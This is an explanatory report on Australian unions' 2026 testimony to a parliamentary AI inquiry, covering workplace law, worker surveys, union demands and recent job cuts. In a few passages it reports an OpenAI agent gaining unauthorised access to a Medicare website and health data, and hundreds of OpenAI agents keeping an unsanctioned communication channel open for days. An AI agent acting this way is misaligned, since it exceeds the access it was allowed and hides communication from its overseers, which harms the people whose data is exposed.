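# Australian unions and workplace AI protections at the 2026 parliamentary inquiry

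## What was the inquiry, and how is work regulated in Australia?

In early November 2026 the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national body that most Australian unions belong to, appeared before a federal parliamentary inquiry into artificial intelligence. Its secretary, Melissa Donnelly, said AI was exposing workers to job losses, intrusive monitoring and unexplained decisions. She asked for enforceable rules and a regulator. Sugue (2026) covered the appearance for the technology news site IT Brief in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*.

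The ACTU spoke to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had members from both houses of Parliament, so this was not a Senate inquiry, despite that headline. The committee had about three months to do its work.

### The committee and its powers

Australia's federal Parliament consists of the House of Representatives, where a majority decides who governs, and the Senate, where governments usually lack a majority. A joint committee has members from both houses. A select committee is temporary and dissolves once it has reported. Parliament sets one up to investigate and report on a single issue, as MLex's *New parliamentary committee on AI to be established in Australia* (2026) noted on the day this committee was created.

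Such a committee can invite written submissions, question witnesses in public and ask for documents. It can also summon a witness who declines an invitation, though committees seldom do. Parliamentary privilege protects what witnesses say, so a union official can criticise a named employer there without risking a defamation suit. The committee produces a report with recommendations, but it can't make law or order a company or a minister to do anything. The government is free to decline to act on the recommendations, and they change the law only if someone introduces a bill and both houses pass it.

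The government can also take its time responding to an inquiry. The Senate has a standing request for responses within three months. An earlier Senate inquiry, by the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, began in March 2024 and published its final report that November. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months later.

On 20 August 2026, each house of parliament passed a resolution creating the new committee. The conservative opposition, the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties, had proposed it, and the Labor government agreed to support it. Writing for the Coalition in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support. They said the committee would study AI's effects on national security, productivity, competitiveness, living standards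 and communities, as well as data sovereignty (roughly, Australian control over Australian data) and the adequacy of existing laws.

Work is not prominent in that list. In the briefing *From patchwork to playbook*, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Clayton Utz, counted 13 areas of focus for the inquiry. They expected questions about skills and jobs to come up under productivity, competitiveness and living standards, and they listed employment law as one of many general laws that the committee might test for gaps. The unions therefore had to win attention for work in an inquiry that covered many other subjects.

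They also arrived after the government had made some large decisions. Webb and colleagues report that by the time the committee existed, the government had announced an Office of AI inside the Prime Minister's department, promised mandatory Australian standards for AI and foreshadowed legislation for early 2027. It had also ruled out a single regulatory framework for AI across the whole economy. The committee could still influence what went into the legislation, and it was not yet settled who would have to obey the standards.

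Labor MP Jo Briskey chaired the committee. Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, who signed the opposition's statement with two others, was its other leader. Some press reports call Duniam deputy chair and others co-chair. Most members came from the two major parties. *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a GetUp petition on a campaigning website, named Kate Chaney, the MP for Curtin in Western Australia, as the only independent.

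The petition's main complaint was about speed. Submissions closed on 14 September, which by its count left the public 16 working days to address 14 terms of reference (the lawyers counted 13). It also suggested that the major parties had very likely settled the findings in advance. It had no evidence for that beyond the timetable, and the inquiry had not yet held a hearing with the big AI companies. The complaint about time is more credible, because the 2024 Senate inquiry had about eight months from creation to final report, while this one had until 30 November, a little over three months, to cover a wider subject.

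### From the October hearings to the ACTU's appearance

The hearing that drew the most attention took place in Sydney on 6 October, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on the witness list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reported that, before the hearing, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, had gained unauthorised access to a website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and to non-sensitive health data held there. OpenAI apologised.

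The arguments around that hearing were mostly about AI developers. Anthropic asked governments to impose safety obligations on AI companies, and asked Australia for copyright exemptions so that it could train models there. The ABC, the national public broadcaster, disputed the industry's claim that AI companies could not feasibly strike deals with so many copyright owners. Google submitted that existing laws covered AI and that regulation should proceed sector by sector. Briskey described a broader aim, saying the inquiry would seek to ensure that AI benefited Australians and not only the companies building it.

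Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* the next day that it was disappointing the committee had not asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh appeared as a witness on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions.

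On 13 October, between those two hearings, the committee gave the government early advice in an open letter to the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, with more than six pages of suggestions. It urged the government to change copyright settings so that Australian creators keep control of their work and are paid for it. It also wanted more investment in critical AI infrastructure and closer oversight of government systems, to reduce the risk of data breaches. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) highlighted these recommendations, none of which is about work. Briskey said that not every member agreed with the overall approach, but that the committee had reached consensus on the letter.

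David Pocock, an independent senator, said the Prime Minister's office had checked and marked up a copy of the document before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the marked-up copy, in which a senior adviser had made multiple suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock complained that the adviser had vetted the recommendations in advance and that Briskey had no time to consider changes. More broadly, he worried that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" instead of providing real scrutiny. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was still working independently, and Briskey described the exercise as "getting above politics".

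The leaders' reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a committee can be collegial across party lines and still show its drafts to the government it is advising. But the marked-up copy shows only that an adviser read the letter early and commented on it. AAP did not report that any suggestion had changed the final text, and Duniam, an opposition senator, had no obvious reason to cover for a Labor Prime Minister. The episode matters to the unions' case mainly as a reason for caution about the committee's recommendations. Those that match what the government had already planned are weak evidence of the committee's independent judgment.

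Hearings continued in Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne in the week of the letter. The ACTU appeared in the first week of November, when the committee had less than four weeks left. The committee finished early. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the committee had handed down its final report, with more than 40 recommendations.

### The unions

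The ACTU is a federation of unions. Workers join a particular union, usually according to their industry or occupation, and the unions affiliate to the ACTU, which speaks for them in national politics and in cases that affect everybody, such as the annual review of minimum wages. In September, the Finance Sector Union introduced Donnelly on its website as the ACTU's "newly appointed" secretary when it republished *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, in which Donnelly (2026) argued that an effective AI regulator was overdue. Donnelly had previously led the Community and Public Sector Union, whose members include federal public servants.

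Several affiliates had a direct stake. The Finance Sector Union organises staff in insurers, superannuation (pension) funds and banks, including National Australia Bank, whose job cuts Donnelly raised with the committee. The Transport Workers' Union covers truck and bus drivers, airport ground staff and a growing number of rideshare and delivery workers. Donnelly cited its research on driverless taxis in the week the union published it. The Australian Services Union has members in local councils, community services, airlines, call centres and office administration. It made its own submission, and McNamara (2026), in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*, reported its call for a worker-first approach and more openness about the changes employers expect AI to bring.

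The ACTU and three unions were already asking for a worker-centred approach to regulation in May 2024, when the ACTU announced in a media release that it would give evidence with them to the earlier Senate inquiry (ACTU, 2024). The three were the Transport Workers' Union; the SDA, which represents shop, fast-food and warehouse workers; and the National Tertiary Education Union, which represents university staff.

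The Australian Bureau of Statistics found that 13.1 per cent of employees, about one in eight, belonged to a union in August 2024. Unions' influence extends beyond their members because the two main instruments they help to shape, awards and enterprise agreements, apply to every employee within their scope.

### How the law fits together

The Fair Work Act 2009 is the basis of most Australian employment law. It covers nearly all private-sector employees, along with federal public servants and some state public servants. Following one worker, such as a customer service officer at a large bank, is the easiest way to see how its parts connect.

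The National Employment Standards are at the bottom, a set of minimum entitlements that are written into the Act and that no contract can remove. They include limits on weekly hours, paid leave, notice of termination and, for most employees outside small businesses, redundancy pay when the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. The Act also gives many employees a remedy for unfair dismissal.

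The next layer above the standards is a modern award, a legally binding set of minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation. There are more than 100, and the bank officer is covered by the Banking, Finance and Insurance Award. Its terms include minimum pay for each grade of job, overtime rates and a consultation duty, which requires the employer to tell workers about certain major changes and consider their views, but not to get their consent.

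A big bank will usually have an enterprise agreement as well, which is a collective agreement that the employer negotiates with its staff, normally through their union, and that the staff then vote on. While it is in force, it replaces the award. To be approved, it must leave workers better off overall than the award would, and it cannot undercut the National Employment Standards. A union with enough bargaining power can use an agreement to secure things the law doesn't require, including limits on how the employer uses AI. Australian law permits strikes only in connection with bargaining for a new agreement, so if the bank introduces an unpopular system in the second year of a four-year deal, its staff cannot lawfully stop work over it.

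The Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal, administers much of this system. It sets and varies awards, approves enterprise agreements, hears unfair dismissal claims and helps to settle disputes, though it can impose a decision in a dispute only where the Act or an agreement gives it that power. Awards are one way to introduce AI rules without new legislation, because the Commission can vary them itself. A separate body, the Fair Work Ombudsman, investigates breaches. Unlike a voluntary code, the standards, awards and agreements are enforceable in court. The Ombudsman, a union or the affected worker can take an employer to court for breaking them, and the court can order compensation and penalties.

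Most of this applies to employees but not to independent contractors, although since 2024 the Commission has been able to set minimum standards for some gig workers on digital platforms. The distinction comes up repeatedly in AI policy. When the federal employment department, DEWR, responded to an earlier parliamentary report on workplace technology, it used "employees" loosely to include contractors, volunteers, gig workers and job applicants. It warned readers to check the relevant legislation for the legal requirements that apply to each group.

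Work health and safety law runs alongside the Fair Work system. It requires a business to prevent physical and psychological harm from work, so far as reasonably practicable, and it protects contractors as well as employees. The business must find and deal with hazards, whether an unguarded machine or a punishing workload set by software. Unlike the Fair Work system, the law doesn't set entitlements such as pay rates or notice periods. Inspectors can enter workplaces and order improvements, and serious breaches are crimes.

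The states, the territories and the federal government each have their own workplace safety statute and regulator. Most have adopted a common model law with local variations, but Victoria has kept a separate act that imposes broadly similar duties. The federal statute covers only federal agencies and certain large companies in the federal workers' compensation scheme. The states also run most workers' compensation and employ most teachers, nurses and police, often under their own industrial laws. They write most of the rules on surveillance devices, which differ between states. Western Australia keeps its own industrial relations system for people who work for unincorporated businesses such as sole traders and partnerships.

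So a rule about AI at work could go in any of several places, and the federal Parliament controls only some of them. Parliament of Australia's *The Future of Work*, the report that DEWR was answering, recommended that the Fair Work Commission review the National Employment Standards where new technology has changed how jobs are designed, that the federal government review modern awards in high-risk industries, and that the states and territories help make the relevant laws more consistent. The joint select committee could ask the federal government to act on the first two, but the third needs the agreement of eight other governments.

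## What did the unions tell the committee, and what did they ask for?

Donnelly's main complaint was that employees have little control over how AI is introduced at work. Sugue, who quotes the testimony at length, reports complaints about job losses, monitoring and unexplained decisions. Sugue also reports complaints that employers seldom consult workers meaningfully, that work is becoming more intense, and that AI systems are trained on workers' output without their proper consent.

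### Donnelly's evidence

On job losses, Donnelly cited National Australia Bank's decision to cut 2,500 roles and the Transport Workers' Union's estimate that driverless taxis could eliminate up to 85,600 jobs, both from that same week. Donnelly didn't claim to know that AI was behind the bank's cuts, but complained that management had refused to tell the union whether it was.

On monitoring, Donnelly mostly passed on workers' questions about whether the boss was tracking them in the changeroom, what data employers were collecting on them, and what employers were doing with it. Donnelly named no employer that had put a tracker in a changeroom, so that question is better read as a fear than as an allegation.

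The unions also made their complaint about unexplained decisions partly by asking whether AI would decide who gets hired. The ACTU added that employers were deploying systems without explaining how they worked or what data they collected, and that workers in those workplaces reported more intensive management, worse jobs and greater safety risks. These problems could be connected. For example, a warehouse worker who doesn't know what the software measures can't tell whether an impossible target is a deliberate policy or a mistake, and may cut corners on safety to meet it.

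The unions complained that employers break the existing rule on consultation and that the rule applies too late. In *AI* (2026), a February media release, the ACTU warned employers that the law already obliged them to consult once they decided to adopt AI that was likely to change people's jobs. It had written to employer groups to remind them, and it threatened a coordinated response against any employer that ignored the duty. It also pointed out that many union-negotiated agreements require consultation before the employer decides. Better enforcement would deal with the first complaint, but the second needs a change to the law or to many more agreements.

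The claim about training AI on workers' output is the least developed. It could refer to an employer using recordings of its call centre staff to build a system that answers calls, or to AI companies copying books, music and research from the internet. In a September opinion piece, Donnelly complained of the "theft of their creative and academic content", which sounds like copying by AI companies. But at the hearing Donnelly listed the problem among the failings of workplace rules, which sounds more like something employers do. The two problems have different culprits and would need different laws, and Sugue's report includes no example of either.

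Donnelly also told the committee that workers had "strikingly little trust" in how AI was affecting their jobs. Donnelly heads a federation and was relaying what its affiliates had heard from their members, so the affiliates had more direct evidence.

### What workers and their delegates described

The Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU) appeared on 30 October, a few days before the ACTU. The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026) covers the evidence of the union's new leader, Rebecca Fawcett, and of Ikini Frape, a worker who represents colleagues as a union delegate.

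Frape argued that AI could make burnout worse by taking away routine administrative tasks, which she said were essential for "giving the brain a break" during very complex work. A public servant who deals with distressed people all day has a harder day without forms to fill in between them, even if the hours stay the same. An estimate of hours saved would miss this added strain.

Citing an MIT study, Frape said that AI use could erode critical thinking and problem-solving, and potentially increase the risk of dementia. The dementia claim is speculative because AI chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, too short a time to reveal an effect on a disease that usually develops over decades.

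The CPSU's main example was robodebt, an unlawful scheme in which the government used automated tax data to falsely accuse welfare recipients of owing it money. Frape asked whether staff and customers would understand how an AI system had reached a decision, who would be responsible for a mistake, and how a customer could get it corrected. Frape also asked what staff could do when they knew the system was wrong, "as they tried to do during robodebt". Robodebt relied on crude averaging of people's incomes, which most people would not now call AI. It is strong evidence of what can happen when an agency automates decisions and ignores its staff, but it doesn't show how accurate newer systems would be.

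Frape also raised consent, but in a different form from the ACTU. Frape worried that AI systems would absorb First Nations people's cultural and intellectual knowledge without their permission, and that others would then use it in ways that damaged their livelihoods.

The Finance Sector Union presented interviews with people in frontline, technical and management roles across banking, insurance and superannuation. Its national assistant secretary, Nicole McPherson, also appeared before the committee, and the union published a report, *No Longer a Hypothetical*. The Guardian (CPA)'s *Finance workers* (2026) reprints the union's summary (this *Guardian* is the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, unrelated to the better-known one). The union changed the workers' names. "Amelia" got no structured training and was told to figure it out. "Alan" said that no one seemed to know what was happening.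 Another worker was concerned that AI might have access to privileged legal advice, the confidential communications between a client and a lawyer.

Interviewees also said that AI had given customers false information, leaving staff to fix the errors and frontline workers to deal with the frustrated customers. McPherson said more generally that work becomes more intense when AI produces more material than a person can safely check. This explains work intensification more clearly than anything in Donnelly's reported testimony, and it doesn't depend on bad intentions. A manager could introduce a drafting tool in good faith and still leave one employee responsible for checking three times as many documents.

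Interviews like these establish that such things happen in some finance workplaces, but not how often. The union also reported that most finance workers saw benefits in AI, a finding it had no obvious reason to invent, and McPherson insisted that its members were "not anti-AI".

### What the unions' surveys found

The unions relied on surveys of workers for evidence of frequency. The Finance Sector Union, which has the longest series, surveyed 2,200 finance workers in November and December 2024, according to its report *AI in the finance sector* (2025), and repeated the survey in 2025. The comparison below draws on that report and two later publications by the union, *AI use doubles but protections remain woefully inadequate* and *AI use has doubled*.

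| Finance workers who... | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| often use AI | 19% | 36% |
| never use AI | 24% | 13% |
| believe AI threatens their job security | 60% | 70% |
| have had no conversation at work about AI | more than 75% | 73% |

The last row is the most useful. AI use nearly doubled in a year, but the share of workers who had never had a conversation about it hardly changed. Whether a conversation happened is a factual question, so the answer depends less on mood than an answer about job security does. These figures don't prove that employers broke the law, though, because not every new tool is a major change that triggers the duty to consult.

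The share of workers who believed AI threatened jobs rose by ten points, and at the Commonwealth Bank it was 81 per cent in 2025. These figures measure workers' fears about job security, and their predictions may be wrong.

About half of the respondents in 2025 said monitoring at their workplace was high or very high. The Australia Today's *Every click is monitored* reported that more than half felt this monitoring harmed their wellbeing. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as high, and a bank may monitor staff heavily for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as preventing fraud.

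Another problem is that the survey percentages probably overstate concern about AI across the industry. In *Finance workers looking for transparency, voice and fairness*, the Finance Sector Union launched a campaign for more openness about AI and encouraged workers to add their voices by filling in a survey. People who are worried about AI are more likely to respond to an invitation like that. The changes from year to year are a little more reliable than the percentages themselves, provided that the union recruited people in much the same way each time.

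McNamara reports survey results from the Australian Services Union's submission. The share of responding members who expected AI to change their role significantly within three years rose from 39.9 per cent in 2025 to 51.3 per cent in 2026. Almost half put fear of replacement among their top three concerns. These figures again measure expectations and fears, but the survey also covered what had already happened: 32.5 per cent had received training, and 33.2 per cent reported consultation specifically about AI. The percentages don't show how many members responded, and this union, too, surveyed its own members.

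In an earlier survey by the same union, more than 80 per cent of white-collar workers had not been offered any AI training or consultation, according to Gramenz in *Workers call for support, training as AI 'irresistible'*. If the questions were comparable, employers have improved somewhat, though about two-thirds of the union's respondents still go without. The union could fairly use the later figures to argue for a legal requirement, while an employer group could use the trend to argue that practice is improving without one.

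Unions NSW, the peak body for unions in New South Wales, published a poll of workers in February 2026, outside the inquiry. According to its media release, carried by Medianet (2026), 31 per cent of respondents said they had some or a lot of influence over AI at work. Strong majorities wanted tougher regulation, including consultation requirements, limits on invasive surveillance and openness about decisions made by algorithms. That support is hard to weigh, because few people will tell a pollster that they favour invasive surveillance, and questions like these don't measure what respondents would give up to prevent it.

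The surveys give the most support to the claim about poor consultation and some support to the claim about monitoring. The results above provide no evidence about whether employers or AI companies are training systems on workers' output.

### The ACTU's four demands

Donnelly asked for four things, and they would bind different people.

| Demand | Who would have to act or comply |
|---|---|
| Stronger rights for workers | Employers |
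| A regulator with enforcement powers | Employers and technology providers, once the government has created it |
| Rules in place before major US developers may train models in Australia | The government first, then the frontier AI companies |
| National investment in domestic AI | The government |

The testimony Sugue reports describes the first demand only in general terms, but an earlier ACTU media release, *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI*, gives more detail. The ACTU proposed requiring employers to reach "AI Implementation Agreements" with their workforce. These would include guarantees on job security, skills and retraining, openness about how the employer uses the technology, and protection for workers' privacy and data. This is a much bigger demand than better consultation, because an employer that has to reach an agreement needs its workers' consent.

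The ACTU has described the regulator it wants in more than one way. In the earlier release, it wanted a new National AI Authority, under a national Artificial Intelligence Act, to support the workplace agreements. In September, Donnelly proposed giving the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, an existing government body, more powers so that it could license AI models. At the hearing, Donnelly asked for a regulator that would oversee the use of AI in workplaces and uphold labour protections. Then, in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, dated 10 November, the ACTU called for significant penalties for AI companies that didn't comply.

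Licensing AI models and policing employers are different jobs. A licensing body would need people who can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, while a workplace regulator would need inspectors who can go into a call centre and find out how its software sets targets. One agency could do both, but a government could also create only the licensing body and announce that it had met the unions' demand for a regulator, without doing anything about how employers use AI.

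The licensing proposal is the most detailed of the ACTU's ideas. It would require developers to be open about their products on an ongoing basis, including through regular safety audits, guardrails against high-risk uses, effective governance and mandatory reporting of major incidents. Donnelly wanted obligations to reduce risk to apply also to "deployers", organisations that use someone else's AI model, so a bank with a customer service chatbot would presumably count. But the dangers Donnelly listed to justify licensing were mostly public ones, such as child sexual abuse material, disinformation and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Unless "high-risk use" covers activities such as hiring, rostering and discipline, a developer could meet every condition of the licence without addressing the complaints from the November hearing.

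The ACTU set out the demand for investment in a separate document, the *Joint Statement on Sovereign AI Capability in Australia*, which it published on 1 October with AI research bodies including the University of New South Wales AI Institute. The partners defined sovereign capability as the ability to build, adapt, evaluate, run and maintain AI systems on computing and data infrastructure that Australians own or control, even if foreign services are cut off. They proposed a national effort coordinated by the government and listed Singapore, Germany, Japan, Canada and others as already spending heavily.

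The economic argument is that jobs and profits would then stay in Australia. That's reasonable as industry policy, but it offers limited protection to someone whose job AI can do, because an Australian system can replace a bank clerk as well as an American one can. The statement addresses this by giving funding priority to AI that "augments work", meaning tools that help workers rather than replace them. It's doubtful that a funding body could tell these apart in advance, since a tool that doubles what one person can do may also let an employer keep half as many people. The research bodies that signed the statement would be natural recipients of the funding.

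### Why the ACTU tied workers' rights to developers' access

The ACTU made rules for AI at work part of an argument about where American companies may train their models. This may seem odd, because a frontier AI company like OpenAI doesn't draw up rosters for staff at an employer like National Australia Bank.

The AI companies wanted concessions from Australia, such as the copyright exemptions that Anthropic had asked for. Once the government has granted these, it has less to bargain with, and the unions have less chance of getting anything in return. The ACTU therefore said in the November release that regulatory protections "must be a precondition" of frontier training in Australia.

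This would put pressure on the companies, but perhaps more on the government. Ministers who wanted the investment would have to pass the protections first, and the unions could try to get workplace rules into the same package. That is the most plausible way for a condition on OpenAI to help a bank worker. It would only work if the government counted workplace rules among the required protections, and it could just as easily settle for safety rules that bind only developers.

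A company that dislikes the conditions can also avoid them by training its model in another country and selling the finished product to Australians, so the threat is only as strong as the company's wish to train in Australia. Donnelly's September proposal included a stronger threat, the power to ban a model from the Australian market if it caused harm by operating unsafely, wherever it had been trained. But a ban would also hurt the Australian businesses and workers who used the model, so a government might never impose one.

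Donnelly argued that Australia could set terms despite its small size. It could work with other democracies, but someone had to move first, and its ban on social media for under-16s had already led other countries to consider the same approach. Donnelly also argued that the United States no longer left the companies alone, because President Trump already acted as a de facto regulator by approving new models or withholding approval. The social media ban suggests that big technology companies will accept Australian rules they dislike in order to stay in the market. The comparison is limited, however, because an age limit takes away only some of a platform's users, while a company that lost its licence would lose the whole country.

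Donnelly also argued that the companies had shown they could not regulate themselves. In September Donnelly cited the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept an unsanctioned communication channel going for days. By November Donnelly was citing the Medicare breach, telling the committee that OpenAI "could not even be bothered to send an email to the right address" afterwards. Both incidents are good reasons to regulate developers, but neither is direct evidence of how employers behave.

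### Where the other unions' demands differed

The CPSU asked for a pause on automated decision-making for complex decisions, which isn't among the ACTU's four demands. Fawcett told the committee about a town hall meeting of 400 people at which 98 per cent voted to stop such use until the government had a "clear and mandatory" framework. The voters were people who came to a union meeting, so the result can't be taken as the view of the public service as a whole. The demand is quite narrow. It would bind the government, both as an employer and when it makes decisions about citizens, and it wouldn't affect simple automated decisions.

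Fawcett was also concerned that if AI lets public servants do more, a government might treat the extra capacity as a budget saving and cut staff before anyone knows whether the tools work. The union's submission cited a British government analysis that had estimated billions of dollars in savings from automating public services without considering whether existing AI models could deliver them. Treasury officials partly supported the union when they told the inquiry that they had not formally calculated the net national benefit of investing in AI infrastructure. One of them, Jeremy Lawson, said that any single figure would be "too rubbery" to base decisions on alone, but that the long-term economic upside remained substantial. Their evidence was about infrastructure spending rather than staff cuts, so it doesn't settle whether the savings would appear.

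The Finance Sector Union's demands are closer to the daily concerns of people who expect to keep working with AI. After the first survey, McPherson called for secure jobs that work alongside AI, a just transition for workers who lose theirs, training, open communication and genuine consultation. Nearly all of these demands would bind employers. The union is also pursuing them without waiting for Parliament. It has won specific AI clauses at the superannuation fund Cbus and the financial services company Insignia, and wants to make such clauses universal. This approach could bring results sooner than a new act would, but only one workplace at a time and only where the union is strong enough to win them.

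The Australian Services Union asked for openness about coming changes. Workers would learn of them earlier than they do from a redundancy notice, but would not gain the power to refuse them. This request is more modest than the ACTU's implementation agreements and would probably meet less resistance from employers.

In April, outside the inquiry, Gerard Dwyer, national secretary of the shop workers' union (the SDA), wrote that political choices would decide whether AI benefited everyone or a select few. He was writing in a foreword to the John Curtin Research Centre's *For All of Us* (2026).

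## Is AI behind the job losses the unions described?

The ACTU has tied AI to job cuts at the banks National Australia Bank (NAB) and ANZ, at Qantas, and at the design software company Canva. At Qantas the immediate cause is offshoring. The reasons the other three gave fit ordinary cost cutting as well as they fit AI replacing staff. National statistics are a better guide to AI's overall effect, and in Australia they show little damage so far.

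### National Australia Bank

On 20 October NAB said it would cut up to 2,500 roles by mid-2027, including up to 1,500 by the end of 2026. The full cut is about 6 per cent of its workforce of more than 40,000, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026). Donnelly told the committee the bank had announced the cuts "just this week", so the ACTU probably gave this evidence in late October, about two weeks before the press reported it.

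The bank said it was mainly shrinking its corporate functions, with no material effect on customer-facing banking jobs. Donnelly said the cuts included technology and engineering jobs. Staff learned of the cuts by email just as a release went to shareholders, according to The New Daily's *How NAB workers found out about layoffs* (2026), and the Finance Sector Union complained that the email gave little detail about which roles would go. That detail would be one of the best clues to the cause, because software is more likely to explain cuts to staff who reconcile accounts by hand than cuts to their managers.

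NAB blamed its job cuts on a harder economy, more demanding customers, competition and "rapid technological change". Its announcement didn't mention AI. The chief executive, Andrew Irvine, talked about reducing duplication and making decisions faster. Reuters' *Australia's NAB to cut up to 2,500 jobs* (2026) lists funding growth and technology among the bank's aims, which suggests AI could lead to job losses even where it doesn't do the work itself, because a bank can cut staff to pay for software.

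Offshoring explains only a little of the job losses at NAB. The union said NAB had told it that about 180 roles, roughly 7 per cent of the total, would move to the bank's offices in Vietnam and India. The bank also plans to use far fewer consultants and outside contractors, so it doesn't seem to be handing the rest of the work to them.

NAB expects the restructure to cost about $300 million before tax, compared with about $80 million in each of the two previous years. That is $120,000 per role if all 2,500 are cut, though some of the money will pay for redeployment and redesign. The bank's profit fell by only about 3 per cent in the 2025 financial year, to $6.76 billion, so it is not in distress. But The New Daily described its results as well below analysts' expectations, and companies often cut costs when their results disappoint investors.

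The union says it met NAB executives on the day of the announcement and that they refused to confirm whether AI was the cause. Sugue quotes Donnelly as saying that Irvine had "gone to the media to deny a connection with AI" by the time Donnelly gave evidence. Donnelly asked why Irvine had not told the workers this. The question is fair, but not telling the workers doesn't make the denial false. The denial could also be true in a narrow sense, if AI had not replaced the 2,500 people but the bank was cutting their jobs partly to free up money for AI.

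On 9 October, eleven days before the announcement, NAB's group executive for technology and AI, Pete Steel, told the committee that the bank had not lost any full-time-equivalent employees to AI. He said it had instead moved people into customer-facing roles and created some new jobs managing AI. Steel added that this "will only go so far" and that all workforces in Australia would eventually start to change in size and shape.

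This evidence supports both sides. It includes a denial made to parliament before the cuts became a public controversy. But it also describes a bank where AI is reducing manual work and staff are moving into customer-facing work. Such a bank would eventually have more people in its corporate functions than it needed, and NAB is now cutting jobs in those functions. A bank with too many layers of management would also cut jobs there.

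### ANZ

In *'2500 jobs gone'* (Howell, 2026), the economist Saul Eslake called NAB's cuts inevitable after "massive layoffs" at ANZ. His explanation doesn't depend on AI, because Australia's four big banks sell much the same products, and when one lowers its costs, investors want to know why the others haven't.

ANZ announced in September 2025 that about 3,500 employees and about 1,000 contractors would leave over the following year. It said it wanted to remove duplication and stop work that didn't fit its priorities. The Finance Sector Union condemned the cuts. In its media release of 10 November 2026, the ACTU mentioned "sackings" at ANZ but didn't say how many there were or how AI was involved. Of the four cases, this is the weakest evidence for the unions' claim, although a bank that removes duplication may well be using software to do it.

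### Qantas

Qantas announced on 10 November that a multi-year deal with the consulting firm Accenture would affect about 850 corporate jobs, or 3 per cent of its Australian workforce of 28,000. Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work and its Australian teams will do some, according to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026). Finance, procurement, human resources and marketing will move first, according to Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026). The airline expects the first changes to be in place by mid-2027. It promised to consult staff and unions before deciding what would happen to each person, and to find people other roles where it could.

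At Qantas, people in India will take over the work first, and automation and AI will change it "over time". Yet the chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, explained the decision largely in terms of AI. CNA's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs* (2026) quotes her saying that leading organisations were well advanced in using AI to transform how they work, and that "standing still is not an option for us". Some headlines also emphasised AI. Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) is one example, though its summary line mentions only the shift of back-office work to India.

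The unions disagreed about whether AI was behind the job cuts at Qantas. The Australian Services Union, whose members include airline staff, accused Qantas of using AI as an excuse to send jobs to India instead of investing in the technology locally, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). On the same day, the ACTU said that Qantas was cutting and outsourcing the jobs "as the company accelerates its use of AI". The services union's account fits the facts better. Qantas also had ordinary reasons to save money, since its annual profit had fallen 19.7 per cent to $1.29 billion and fuel prices were rising.

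Hudson's explanation may still have some substance. The deal is also supposed to modernise the airline's back-end systems and data, and work on tidy, modern systems is easier to automate. If AI later takes over some of that work, many of the jobs lost will be those of Accenture's staff in India, and those losses won't appear in Australian statistics.

### Canva

Canva told its staff on 3 November that 1,271 of them, or 22 per cent, would lose their jobs, change roles or have to relocate. The number of job losses is therefore smaller than 1,271, and some of the lost jobs may be outside Australia.

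The Straits Times' *Canva announces layoffs, job changes for about 22% of workforce* (2026) reports that Canva's growth had slowed for the first time in ten years. The chief executive, Melanie Perkins, wanted a simpler company with smaller teams, fewer niche roles and more of its work in Sydney. Most hybrid staff will have to work in the office two or three days a week from January. The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* says these were the first job cuts since Canva was founded in 2013, and quotes the company on "consolidating overlapping responsibilities".

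AI may still have played a part, perhaps through Canva's customers. Someone who can ask a chatbot for a poster has less reason to pay for design software, so Canva could need fewer employees even if AI did none of their work. The Straits Times mentions AI and wider changes in the software industry as pressure on firms to do more with fewer people. The Information's headline points to a rollout that went badly, which is nearly the opposite of AI working well enough to replace staff.

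### AI washing, and the opposite temptation

"AI washing" means blaming AI for job cuts that an employer made for other reasons. It lets a chief executive appear to have a plan instead of admitting the mistake of hiring too many people. Qantas is the most likely example among the four, because its immediate plan is to have people in another country do the work.

Qantas shares rose by 6.34 per cent on the day of its announcement. Shares in NAB, whose announcement did not mention AI, fell by almost 2 per cent. Two share prices are not enough to show that investors reward companies for mentioning AI, and Qantas investors may simply have liked the prospect of cheaper labour.

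Employers can also have reasons to play AI down, so their denials deserve about as much scepticism as their boasts. NAB said it had not lost employees to AI while giving evidence to a parliamentary committee that was about to make recommendations to the government. A bank also needs its staff to help introduce AI, and people who think they are training their own replacement may not cooperate. Admitting that AI had led to job losses would strengthen the union's bargaining position and could raise the question of whether the employer should have consulted earlier.

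Whether AI caused a job loss is hard to establish because it depends on what the employer would have done without AI, which outsiders never see. People inside the company may have evidence that comes close, such as the business case that went to the board, the staffing plan from before the software arrived, or records of which tasks the software has taken over. Outsiders can watch whether the same amount of work continues with fewer people, and whether contractors or an overseas office have taken it on. But that takes months, and the layoffs are in the news for only a few days.

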